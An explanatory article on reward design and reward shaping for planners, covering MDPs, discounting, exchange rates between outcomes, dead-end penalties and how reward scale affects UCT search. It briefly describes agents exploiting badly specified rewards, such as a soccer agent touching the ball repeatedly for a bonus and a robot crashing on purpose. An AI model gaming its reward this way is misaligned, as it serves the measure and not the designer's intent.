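# Reward design and reward shaping in planning and search: setting reward values and preserving optimal behaviour

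## Rewards, planning and optimal behaviour

A planner is an algorithm that chooses actions by predicting where each one is likely to lead. In most artificial intelligence planners, a person assigns a reward to every event that matters, and the algorithm adds up the rewards along each possible course of events and picks the action with the highest expected total. Reward design means choosing those rewards. Reward shaping is the narrower task of adding rewards to an existing set, usually so that the algorithm arrives at good behaviour with less computation or experience.

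The designer of a delivery robot has to assign values to arriving, to falling down a stairwell and to each second of delay. Together, these values determine how much risk the robot will take to save a minute. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, give a starker example, a medical treatment with three possible outcomes: healthy, unchanged and dead. If these are scored 1, 0 and −10, a program that maximises the expected score will recommend any treatment that cures more than ten patients for each one it kills. If death is scored −100 instead, the ratio becomes a hundred to one. Every choice of numbers implies some such ratio. To avoid this, Joppen and Fürnkranz propose ranking the outcomes without scoring them, but their simplest ranking method would accept a treatment that killed 49% of patients if it cured the rest. They then add a way of marking death as much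 worse than the other outcomes, which reintroduces some notion of distance between outcomes.

### The Markov decision process

The standard model behind this arithmetic is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s' | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward R(s, a, s') for that transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is the sum

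G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

in which later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the discount factor two purposes. It keeps the sum finite when the process never ends (provided γ is below 1 and the rewards have a bound), and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86, and after 17 steps 0.84. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. At γ = 1 delay costs nothing, which can leave a planner without direction: in Murphy's example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end, stepping towards the goal and stepping away from it have the same value from the middle cell, because the agent can always turn round later. At γ = 0.9 the two actions are worth 0.9 and about 0.73, and the tie disappears. So γ is also a number that the designer has to choose, and it changes behaviour just as the rewards do.

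The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy after that. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. A finite MDP always has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness. It may have several, but they all share the same values, V∗ and Q∗, and these satisfy the Bellman equation:

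V∗(s) = max over a of Q∗(s, a)

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [ R(s, a, s') + γV∗(s') ], summing over next states s'

In words, the value of a state is the value of its best action, and the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The equation replaces a sum over a possibly infinite future with a relation between neighbouring states. Choosing the action with the highest Q∗ value in each state gives an optimal policy.

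A small case shows the equation at work. A robot stands at A, in front of a gap. If it jumps, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and falls into a pit with probability 0.1. If it takes the detour, it moves to B, and from B one more step brings it safely to the goal. Every step earns −1, the goal adds 10, the pit adds −10, and γ = 0.95. The process ends at the goal or in the pit. Working backwards:

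V∗(B) = −1 + 10 = 9

Q∗(A, detour) = −1 + 0.95 × 9 = 7.55

Q∗(A, jump) = −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 7.0

The optimal policy takes the detour, and V∗(A) is 7.55. The margin is small, and changing any one of the three rewards can reverse the choice.

| Goal | Each step | Pit | Q∗(A, jump) | Q∗(A, detour) | Optimal action at A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1 | −10 | 7.0 | 7.55 | detour |
| 10 | −1 | −2 | 7.8 | 7.55 | jump |
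| 10 | −2 | −10 | 6.0 | 5.6 | jump |
| 20 | −1 | −2 | 16.8 | 17.05 | detour |

The last row is perhaps the least intuitive. With a pit penalty of only 2, the robot jumps when the goal is worth 10 but avoids the jump when the goal is worth 20, because it would lose more by falling.

All this assumes that a sum of rewards can express what the designer wants. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that it can express everything we mean by goals and purposes, and Murphy comments that whether this is true depends on what one means by those words. In practice, a single state or transition may not show whether an agent has done what the designer wants, such as shearing a sheep for wool in the video game Minecraft. MineDojo, a system for training Minecraft agents, therefore computes the reward from the last several video frames. Putting more history into the state can often restore the Markov property,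 but it creates many more states.

### How planners use the rewards

When the model is known and small, dynamic programming solves the Bellman equation. Value iteration, the simplest version, starts with a guess for every state's value, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats with the results. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the gap example, starting from zeros, the first sweep gives B its correct value of 9 but gives A only 7.0, because the algorithm evaluates the detour using B's initial value of zero. The second sweep gives A its correct value of 7.55 and completes the calculation.

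Large problems have too many states to plan for each one. Ten variables with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Planners for such problems therefore look ahead only from the current state, and usually not very far. Depth-limited lookahead follows every sequence of actions and its chance outcomes to a fixed depth, adds up the rewards and takes the first action of the best plan. It either counts rewards beyond that depth as zero or uses a leaf evaluation, which is a heuristic estimate of the value still to come. At depth one, with no leaf evaluation, a planner at the edge of the gap compares 7.0 for jumping with −1 for the detour, and jumps. At depth two, with the same rewards, it takes the detour. A leaf evaluation of 9 at B would also lead the depth-one planner to the correct choice, but someone has to supply that estimate.

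Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) spends its effort less evenly. Instead of following every branch to the same depth, it samples trajectories and grows a search tree mostly where the results have been good. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe four steps, which the algorithm repeats until its time runs out:

1. Selection: starting from the root, which stands for the current state, the algorithm chooses actions down through the existing tree until it reaches a state with successors it has not yet tried.
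2. Expansion: it adds one of those successors to the tree.
3. Simulation: from the new state it plays random actions until the process ends or a depth limit cuts it off. This part of the trajectory is the rollout.
4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back up the path and updates the running average of each action it selected on the way down.

UCT is the version of MCTS that settles the choice in the first step with a formula from the theory of multi-armed bandits, problems in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. At each node it selects the action with the highest value of

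X̄(a) + c √( ln n / n(a) )

where X̄(a) is the average result of action a so far, n is the number of visits to the node, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for actions with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. Suppose that after 100 visits one action has an average of 0.6 from 80 trials and another has 0.5 from 20. With c = 2 the scores are about 1.08 and 1.46, so the search tries the second action next, although its record is worse. The value c = 2 corresponds to a common setting with a proof of convergence for rewards between 0 and 1. The bonus contains visit counts and no rewards, so a sensible c for one range of rewards may be a poor one for another.

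The averages also differ from the maximum in the Bellman equation because they include bad trajectories sampled during exploration. They approach the optimal values only as visits concentrate on the better actions, so a search that stops early acts on averages that may still be far from those values.

Shortest-path search can be written as the same problem of maximising return. Path-finding algorithms minimise the total cost of a route. If each edge carries a reward equal to minus its cost, with γ = 1 and no further reward after the goal, the lowest-cost route has the highest return. In Murphy's formulation, every step earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. Control theorists likewise use costs where planning researchers use rewards. The similarity is useful computationally because finding one route does not require a policy for the whole map. Real-time dynamic programming, for example,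 applies the Bellman update only to the states it visits in real or simulated moves, so it concentrates on the part of the problem reachable from the start.

### Judging behaviour and guiding computation

So far, the same rewards have been used to measure how good the robot's behaviour is and to guide the calculation that produces it. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) separates these two uses. The objective reward is the function the designer uses to judge the agent's behaviour, and the internal reward is the function the agent plans or learns with. Designers conventionally use the objective reward for both purposes, but they do not have to.

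The gap example shows why a designer might give the robot an internal reward that differs from the objective reward. Suppose the robot's computer can look only one step ahead, with no leaf evaluation. Given the objective reward, the robot jumps, for an expected return of 7.0. If the designer adds 8.5 to the internal reward for stepping from A to B, the planner compares 7.5 for the detour with 7.0 for the jump and takes the detour. The designer's expected return, which is still measured by the objective reward and so excludes the added 8.5, rises to 7.55. The added reward compensates for the short search, and a planner that could look two steps ahead would not need it. Bratman and colleagues build on a general version of this idea, the optimal reward problem, which is to find the internal reward whose resulting behaviour scores best under the objective reward.

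Reward design covers the choice of terms and values in either function. Reward shaping starts from a reward function R and adds a second function F, so the agent works with R' = R + F. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, by Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, gives this as the most general form of shaping. The encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping* distinguishes shaping from design by starting with a "natural" reward, such as the win or loss in a game or the profit in a financial problem, to which the designer adds rewards for making progress. The terms are not used consistently. Joppen and Fürnkranz, for instance, apply "reward shaping" to the scoring of the three medical outcomes, where there is no earlier reward to add to and "design" would be the better word.

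The term "shaping" comes from animal training. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, traces the practice to a day in 1943 when B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the right movement. Harutyunyan and colleagues date shaping at least as far back as Skinner's 1938 book, but according to Peterson, the rewards in that work were delivered by an apparatus rather than by a trainer's hand. The word first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 article "How to Teach Animals". Robot researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots. Shalizi's review of their later book, *Crawling Towards the Light*, describes a separate program that gave the robot a constant stream of rewards and punishments as it learned tasks such as following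 a light. Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, applied shaping to robots that learned to forage.

In the 1951 article, Skinner explains how to teach a dog to hold its head high. The trainer rewards the dog whenever its head rises above a line on the wall, then chooses a higher line and stops rewarding the old height. By contrast, Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers in machine learning often fix the extra rewards before the agent has done anything, so an agent can keep collecting the reward for an early approximation of the desired behaviour indefinitely. Murphy gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*,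 identified a form of added reward that leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

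## Choosing the basic reward values

Shaping of this kind preserves the optimal policy of the original reward function, even a bad one. If the basic rewards make it optimal for a robot to run a high risk of wrecking itself, the shaped rewards will too, so the basic values have to be chosen first. Many people who use these algorithms get little practice at choosing reward values. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function, whereas in a real application the choice of rewards strongly affects whether the project succeeds.

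A sensible order is to list the outcomes that matter, find a measurable quantity to represent each, and decide how much of one is worth how much of another. The step cost, the values of the final outcomes and the discount factor come last, and the designer has to choose them together because changing one alters the effect of the others.

Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing every objective that comes to mind, asking why each one matters, and repeating the question until the answers produce nothing more basic. For a car journey, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both about time, and "avoid tolls" is about money. This helps designers avoid penalising the same delay twice. It also keeps means to an end out of the reward function. A car penalised for using toll roads, for example, will avoid them even when the toll costs less than the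 fuel for the detour.

Time and money are easy to measure, but collisions and discomfort are harder. Shi and Knox suggest using peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as a measurable proxy for collisions, and passengers' satisfaction ratings as a proxy for discomfort. However, emergency braking also produces high peak acceleration, so penalising peak acceleration discourages some of the manoeuvres that prevent collisions. Where an agent could game a measure, Shi and Knox recommend using several, chosen so that the agent can score well on all of them only by behaving close to how the designer wants.

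### Exchange rates between outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a 4-step route with a 5% chance of a crash at its end, or a safe route of 10 steps. Each step costs 1, a delivery earns R and a crash costs C. There is no discounting. The expected returns are

Short route: −4 + 0.95R − 0.05C

Safe route: −10 + R

The short route wins when −4 + 0.95R − 0.05C > −10 + R. Collecting terms gives 0.05(R + C) < 6, or

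R + C < 120.

If the robot crashes instead of making a delivery, it loses R + C, because it misses the reward R and incurs the penalty C. The short route saves 6 steps but has a 5% risk of a crash, so it is worth taking only if R + C is less than 6/0.05 = 120 steps. Measured in steps, R + C is the longest delay the robot will accept to replace a certain crash with a delivery.

Raising the delivery reward therefore makes the robot more cautious, as it did for the robot at the gap. With R = 50 and C = 50, the robot takes the short route. A designer who wants faster deliveries might raise R to 100, but the robot would then switch to the 10-step route.

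Suppose the robot can also crash on purpose after one step, for a return of −1 − C. Crashing takes nine fewer steps than the safe route, so it gives a higher return when −1 − C > −10 + R, or R + C < 9. Crashing gives a higher return than the short route only when R + C is below 3/0.95, or about 3.16.

| R | C | Short route | Safe route | Deliberate crash | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 41 | 40 | −51 | short route |
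| 100 | 50 | 88.5 | 90 | −51 | safe route |
| 5 | 3 | 0.6 | −5 | −4 | short route |
| 1 | 1 | −3.1 | −9 | −2 | deliberate crash |

With the rewards in the third row, the robot delivers 95% of its parcels when both routes are open. If the short route is closed, it crashes on purpose rather than walk ten steps, which a designer who tested it only with both routes open would miss.

Only ratios and differences matter in these comparisons. If the reward per step is −k instead of −1, the condition becomes R + C < 120k, so multiplying R, C and k by ten does not change which route is optimal (though it can change how UCT searches). Adding 10 to R and subtracting 10 from C also leaves the optimal route unchanged, because both endings improve by the same amount.

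R and C combine into one number here because every trip ends in either a delivery or a crash. Suppose the robot can also put the parcel back on the shelf, which takes one step and earns nothing. The safe route is then better than reshelving only if R − 10 is greater than −1, so R must exceed 9 whatever the value of C. With R = 5 and C = 200, the robot avoids crashes but leaves every parcel on the shelf. In an undiscounted task with a step cost and k possible endings, the designer must set k − 1 independent ratios.

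It is probably easier to start from the exchange rate and work back to the rewards. If avoiding a crash is worth 1,000 steps of delay, then R + C should be 1,000, for example with R = 100 and C = 900. The robot will then accept a detour of up to 50 steps to avoid a 5% risk of crashing, and of up to one step to avoid a 0.1% risk. If either seems absurd to the designer, the original figure was wrong or the outcomes need a finer description. The calculation also works in reverse, from the rewards to the exchange rate, and Knox and colleagues have used it to audit published reward functions for driving.

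Maximising an expected sum treats a 5% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 50. Koenig (1997) observes in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* that people often treat the two differently, for example by buying insurance even though the premium is usually much larger than the average loss. *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs* makes a similar point about high-stakes decisions that a person makes only once, such as whether to go for the million-dollar question on a quiz show. The average is usually a reasonable objective for a robot that makes thousands of deliveries, but it is a less obvious choice for a spacecraft that lands only once.

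Roy's thesis also explores constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour. Instead of setting a penalty C for a crash, the designer could require the robot to crash on at most 1% of trips and let the algorithm find the fastest policy within that limit. The designer no longer has to choose C but must still choose the limit. With the two routes above, the fastest policy that meets the 1% limit picks a route at random, taking the short one on one trip in five, and averages 8.8 steps.

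### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant to every reward, perhaps to make the rewards positive or to centre them on zero, does not change the optimal policy in a task that never ends. A constant c adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy from every state, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

Adding a positive constant c to every reward in a task that ends after T steps raises the return by c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), or by cT without discounting, so longer trajectories gain more. Subtracting a large enough constant makes the optimal policy end the task as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it avoid ending the task at all (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026, *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*).

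The delivery robot shows both effects. With R = 50 and C = 10, the short route is best. Adding 0.6 to every reward lowers the step cost to 0.4 and the threshold for R + C from 120 to 48. R + C is 60, so the robot switches to the safe route. Adding 2 makes every step earn 1, so a robot that can drive in circles will never deliver anything. Subtracting 19 raises the step cost to 20, and the robot then crashes deliberately because crashing is worth −30, compared with −33 for the short route and −150 for the safe route.

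De Asis and colleagues shift the rewards without this effect. To subtract b from every reward, they subtract b on ordinary transitions and b/(1 − γ) on the transition that ends the task. The larger amount is the discounted sum of subtracting b on that transition and on every later step, as if the task continued forever with no other rewards. Every return then falls by b/(1 − γ), however long the trajectory. For b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the final subtraction is 100, whereas the uncorrected shift subtracts only 1 on that transition.

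The formula divides by zero when γ = 1, so De Asis and colleagues provide a second form for undiscounted tasks that end. At γ = 1, this form leaves the ordinary rewards unchanged and subtracts b once, at the end. For the delivery robot, this means lowering R by b and raising C by b, which keeps R + C the same.

Adding the same constant to every reward in an endless task does not change the optimal policy, but it can make that policy harder to learn. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) cites a finding by Naik and colleagues that DQN, which estimates action values with a neural network, performs poorly on two small endless tasks when all the rewards share an offset. De Asis and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the large amount that the average reward can add to every state's value. With an average reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, this amount is 100,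 and the learner has to estimate it along with the differences between actions, which may be tiny by comparison.

### How discounting changes the rates

The condition R + C < 120 holds only without discounting. Suppose the robot discounts by γ per step and receives R or −C on the last step of its trip. The short route then wins when

0.05C < γ(1 − γ⁶)/(1 − γ) + (0.95 − γ⁶)R.

The first term on the right is the discounted penalty for the six extra steps, and the factor γ⁶ in the second accounts for the delivery reward arriving six steps later. Setting γ = 1 gives the earlier condition.

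| γ | Short route wins when | Limit on C at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C < 120 − R | 20 |
| 0.99 | C < 115.9 + 0.17R | 132.9 |
| 0.95 | C < 100.7 + 4.3R | 530.5 |

With R = 100 and C = 100, changing γ from 1 to 0.99 moves the robot from the safe route to the risky one. It also changes the sign in front of R. Without discounting, a larger delivery reward favours the safe route, but at γ = 0.99 it slightly favours the risky one. The sign changes at γ ≈ 0.9915, where six steps of discounting reduce the delivery reward by 5%, the same share that the short route loses to crashes. Below that value, discounting takes more of the reward than crashes do.

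A designer who has worked out exchange rates without discounting needs to recheck them at the γ the planner will use. Koenig gives two standard interpretations of discounting: an agent that can save and borrow at a fixed interest rate, and an agent that dies with a fixed probability after each action. Under the second, γ = 0.99 means a 1% chance of death per step, which would be a reason to hurry. If neither describes the task, γ is there mainly for mathematical reasons, and the designer should keep its effect on behaviour small. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor suits human preferences in general. It uses seven axioms to derive a form of discounting that can vary with the state and action.

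### Goal rewards and step penalties

Often the agent just has to reach a goal quickly. A designer can pay it 1 for arriving and nothing otherwise, or charge it 1 for every action and pay nothing for arriving. Koenig calls these the goal-reward and action-penalty representations. With discounting, they have the same optimal policies. If the agent arrives on step d, its return is γᵈ⁻¹ with the goal reward, and with the step penalty it is

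−(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ) = −1/(1 − γ) + [γ/(1 − γ)] γᵈ⁻¹.

The second return is the first multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant, so the same policies maximise the expected value of both. Without discounting, only the step penalty still favours short routes.

For an agent that has to find the goal without a map, however, the goal reward can make the search far harder than the other design does. Koenig analyses a simple version of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of Q(s, a) for every action. After each move, it revises the estimate for the action taken, using the reward received and the best estimate at the next state. All estimates start at zero, and the agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, breaking ties at random. With the goal reward, the agent receives only zeros until it first reaches the goal, so its estimates stay at zero and it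 wanders at random. The average number of actions it takes to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states.

A corridor gives a simple bad case. In each cell, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. An agent that picks between them uniformly at random needs k forward moves in a row to reach a goal k cells away, which takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 actions on average. That is 2,046 actions for ten cells and about 2.1 million for twenty.

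With the step penalty, an action's estimated value falls the first time the agent tries it, so the agent turns to actions it has not tried. Koenig and Simmons (1996) prove in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that this change to the rewards alone makes the problem tractable, with a worst case of O(n³) actions for Q-learning, where n is the number of states. The result applies to deterministic environments and covers only the actions taken until the agent first reaches the goal, not those needed to learn the best route.

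No algorithm that starts without a map can improve on the cubic bound in general. Koenig and Simmons, in *Exploration with and without a Map*, construct an environment in which any such algorithm may need (n³ − n)/6 steps, or about 167,000 for 100 states, even if it remembers everything it has seen and uses it to plan. In some other environments, building a map helps a great deal. In another of their examples, with 101 states, Q-learning can take 62,475 steps, while a variant that plans with the map it has built so far never needs more than 3,974.

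The goal reward works as well as the step penalty if the estimates start at one instead of zero. These starting estimates are too high, and taking an action that doesn't reach the goal lowers that action's estimate. Koenig proves the same O(n³) bound for this combination. The exponential case therefore comes from pairing a goal reward with starting values of zero, and changing either one avoids it. If the agent can also use the effects of its actions to look one step ahead, the bound drops to O(n²) in both O(n³) cases.

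### Pricing dead ends

The two designs also treat traps differently without discounting. With a step penalty, an agent that gets stuck keeps accumulating penalties forever, so any policy with a chance of getting stuck has an expected return of minus infinity. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study planning around traps such as staircases and steep slopes, and show that the optimal plan under an undiscounted step penalty is guaranteed to reach the goal whenever some plan can do so with certainty.

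Discounting removes the guarantee, because an endless series of −1 step rewards then adds up to only −1/(1 − γ). Suppose the delivery robot gets no delivery reward, and a crash leaves it stuck in a stairwell, still receiving −1 per step. At γ = 0.99, a trip that never ends totals −100. The short route is worth −8.74 and the safe route −9.56, so the robot takes the short route despite a 5% chance of never arriving. At γ = 0.999, an endless trip totals −1,000, and the safe route is much better, at −9.96 compared with −53.8 for the short route. In both cases, the penalty for getting stuck came from the discount factor and was not chosen directly.

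Some problems have dead ends that no policy is certain to avoid. An undiscounted step penalty then gives every policy an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to compare them. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) propose a finite penalty D for cases where the loss from failure is finite. For example, someone has a ticket for a concert in another city that evening. A private jet would almost certainly get them there, while a regular airline is much cheaper but might miss its connection. Missing the concert loses them only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the rational choice. For climbing Everest, where failure may mean death, they instead find the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal and choose the one with the lowest cost.

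Charging D on entry to a dead end has an odd side effect. Suppose a state has only one action, which costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with a small probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is

ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε,

which makes it worse than a dead end, even though the agent can still reach the goal from there. Raising D does not help, because the cost of the state rises too. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up in any state for a payment of D, so no state can cost more than that. This also gives D a clear meaning, the most that reaching the goal is worth.

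They prove that every problem has a threshold above which the finite penalty produces exactly the same optimal policies as the infinite-penalty criterion. For the delivery robot, with no delivery reward, the short route costs 4 + 0.05D and the safe route costs 10, so the threshold is 120. This is the earlier limit on R + C, since D now measures the gap between delivering and crashing. Below the threshold a planner may choose very risky actions, and at the threshold it may be indifferent. In an example from Kolobov and colleagues, one action costs 1 and has a 50% chance of ending in a dead end, while another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner is indifferent between them.

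For two routes, the threshold is the extra cost of the safer one divided by the risk it removes. If the robot's safe route removed a risk of only 0.1%, the threshold would be 6,000. A designer rarely knows these figures for a large problem before solving it. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, but say a suitable value is typically easy to guess by inspecting the problem. In their tests, D = 500 gave policies optimal under both criteria on all 21 benchmark problems, and solving with the finite penalty was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite-penalty version directly.

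They then raised the penalty D to 500 million to test whether the planner had been fast only because the penalty was small. Running times changed by a factor of at most 1.5, because the planner's heuristics identified most dead ends and assigned them the full penalty immediately. With the heuristics off and all cost estimates starting at zero, running times rose by orders of magnitude. Under those conditions, a planner may have to raise the estimated cost of a dead end one step at a time until it reaches D.

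A very large dead-end penalty need not slow a planner down, but it still determines how many steps the agent will take to avoid a given risk. If the penalty D is 500 million, a planner will spend up to 500 steps to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a dead end. That may be right for a climber on Everest, but a delivery robot's penalty is better based on the cost of sending someone to fetch it from the stairwell.

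### Fitting the values to preferences

Many people would struggle to say how many steps of delay would be as bad as a crash, but could say which of two deliveries they prefer. Once measurable variables have been found for the designer's objectives, Shi and Knox's framework uses such comparisons to select some of the variables as reward terms and then to fit the weights.

The selection is meant to avoid rewarding or penalising the same effect several times. It uses a graph with arrows from causes to effects, in which each variable has a cost, such as the cost of measuring it. A variable counts as covered if it is in the reward function or if all its direct causes are covered. The aim is to find the set with the lowest total cost that covers everything the designer cares about. Shi and Knox prove that this is equivalent to a standard maximum-flow problem, which existing algorithms solve in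 polynomial time.

Replacing effects with their causes can remove a trade-off the designer wanted. Suppose a car's speed is the only direct cause of both trip time and collision risk. If speed is also the easiest variable to measure, the algorithm will select it in place of the other two. But a reward equal to a single weight times speed favours driving either as fast or as slowly as possible, depending on the sign of the weight, so the designer can no longer balance time against safety. A designer using the method would have to watch for this and put the downstream variables back.

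The final reward function is a weighted sum, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is the value of one selected variable over the whole trajectory. As with the delivery robot, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change any preferences, so there are n − 1 numbers to find. The method generates two trajectories, and a person chooses the better one. Each choice rules out the weights that are inconsistent with it, and the method selects the next pair so that the answer will rule out a large share of the remaining weights.

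For the robot, the designer has only one ratio to find. If the designer believes that a crash in place of a delivery is as bad as somewhere between 0 and 1,024 extra steps, the first question might be whether it is worse than 512 extra steps, and the next would use 256 or 768, depending on the answer. Ten questions narrow the range to a single step. With n terms, the number of questions grows as n log κ, where κ is n times the size of the starting range divided by the acceptable error. Greater precision therefore requires few extra questions, and the number of terms has a larger effect.

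The proposal assumes that every objective has a measurable stand-in, that someone can supply the causal graph, and that a weighted sum can represent the designer's preferences. A weighted sum cannot, for example, represent a designer who minds the second crash of the day more than the first, unless one of the variables captures that difference. The proposal is formal, and Shi and Knox report no experiments with people or agents.

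They present it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict. Every question divides the set of weights still possible, so some weights remain whatever the answer. But for the same reason, the method cannot detect a careless or inconsistent respondent. One mistaken answer can permanently exclude the right weights, and no later answer will reveal the mistake.

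## How reward scale and encoding change tree search

The relative rewards for different outcomes determine the optimal policy, but a search that has to stop early may not find it. Multiplying every reward by 100, for instance, leaves the optimal policy the same but can change which actions UCT tries, because its exploration bonus does not grow with the rewards.

### Reward scale and the exploration constant

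At a node with two actions and an exploration constant of c = 1, a search might try the first action 99 times and the second once in 100 visits. The exploration bonus is then about 0.22 for the first action and √(ln 100 / 1), or about 2.15, for the second. If the second action's average return is 0.2 lower, its total score is still higher, so the search tries it again.

If all rewards are 100 times larger, the averages differ by 20, and the bonus grows so slowly that the node would need about 10¹⁷⁴ visits before the search tried the action again. If the action is better but its single trial was unlucky, the search will not correct the mistake. If all rewards are 100 times smaller, the averages differ by 0.002, the bonus far outweighs the difference, and the search divides its visits almost equally.

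The table shows roughly how UCT divides 100 visits if each average stays at its true value.

| Rewards multiplied by | Difference in average return | Visits to better action | Visits to worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 77 | 23 |
| 1/100 | 0.002 | 50 | 50 |

In the last case, after 10,000 visits, the search has still chosen the better action only about 5,230 times and the worse one about 4,770 times. This also distorts the averages higher in the tree, because nearly half of the trials they include took the worse action.

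Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025) point out in *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies* that multiplying rewards by μ is equivalent to dividing the exploration constant by μ. To keep UCT's convergence guarantee when returns lie between a and b instead of 0 and 1, a designer has to multiply the constant by b − a. With R = 100 and C = 900, the delivery robot's short route returns either 96 or −904, a range of 1,000, so the usual c = 2 becomes 2,000.

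The larger constant makes small differences slower to detect. Suppose two safe routes differ by six steps. With c = 2,000, the search has to try the longer route more than a million times before that route's exploration bonus falls to 6. A large penalty for a rare disaster thus means the search needs many more simulations to find small improvements among the actions that avoid it.

### Scaling, clipping and normalising

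The simplest remedy is to divide all returns by a known range. In board games, where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, the range is obvious, but in other problems the designer has to work it out. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) discusses an earlier program for the puzzle SameGame that divided scores by the highest score achievable on any board, and notes that such methods need domain knowledge or extensive experiments. If the designer overestimates the range by a factor of 100, the search becomes nearly uniform again.

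Clipping replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit. The designer doesn't need to know the range of rewards to use it, but it can change the optimal policy. If the designer clips the delivery robot's rewards to between −1 and 1, each step still gives −1, a delivery gives 1 and a crash gives −1. The best policy is then to crash on purpose, as the earlier table of routes showed. Clipping is safer when the planner doesn't need to distinguish between rewards beyond the limit.

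MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned, normalises the values inside the search tree. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) gives the formula

Q̄(s, a) = (Q(s, a) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

where Q_min and Q_max are the lowest and highest values in the tree so far. Every value then lies between 0 and 1, whatever the units of the game's score, and only the selection rule uses the normalised values. Multiplying all rewards by 100 multiplies the numerator and denominator equally, so the search does not change. Review authors in *Beyond Games* (2023) found several other programs that use the same remedy.

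Normalising values by their observed range can exaggerate trivial differences. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) gives an example in which all values in the tree lie between 0 and 0.0001. Two actions worth 0.00001 and 0.00005 then receive normalised values of 0.1 and 0.5, although the difference may be only noise. The paper's remedy is to set a minimum for the denominator. With a minimum of 0.01, the normalised values become 0.001 and 0.005. The designer must choose this minimum, which makes the search slightly dependent on reward scale again.

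The opposite problem arises when one extreme value stretches the range. A single branch that ends in a crash can set Q_min for the whole tree and squeeze all the other values together. Schmöcker and colleagues therefore prefer to multiply the bonus by the standard deviation of all the Q values in the tree, which is less sensitive to outliers and takes little compute to update. Some earlier programs multiplied it by the action's own average, Q(a). When returns are negative, this turns the bonus into a penalty for actions with few trials, and using |Q(a)| instead gives the largest bonuses to the worst actions.

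Schmöcker and colleagues compared 12 ways of setting the exploration constant on single-agent planning problems and two-player games, with 100, 500 or 2,500 search iterations per move and at least 2,000 runs for each result. When each method used one setting for every task, the standard-deviation method, with a multiplier of 2, scored on average 40% higher than UCT with its best fixed constant, 16. On Triangle Tireworld, a route-planning problem, it scored 82.6 at 2,500 iterations, while UCT scored 34.4. When both methods were tuned separately for each task, the average advantage fell to 4%. Percentages are a rough measure because some returns are negative or close to zero, but the drop suggests that UCT scored lower mostly because it used one constant across different reward scales.

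The difficulty also affects planners that use heuristic estimates as rewards. *Scale-Adaptive Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation in Classical Planning* (2023) argues that these estimates violate the standard bonus's assumption that all actions at a node share known reward bounds. It proposes a bonus that adjusts to the estimated variance, which in tests outperformed other bonus rules and greedy best-first search, the traditional baseline.

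### Cautious play caused by averaging

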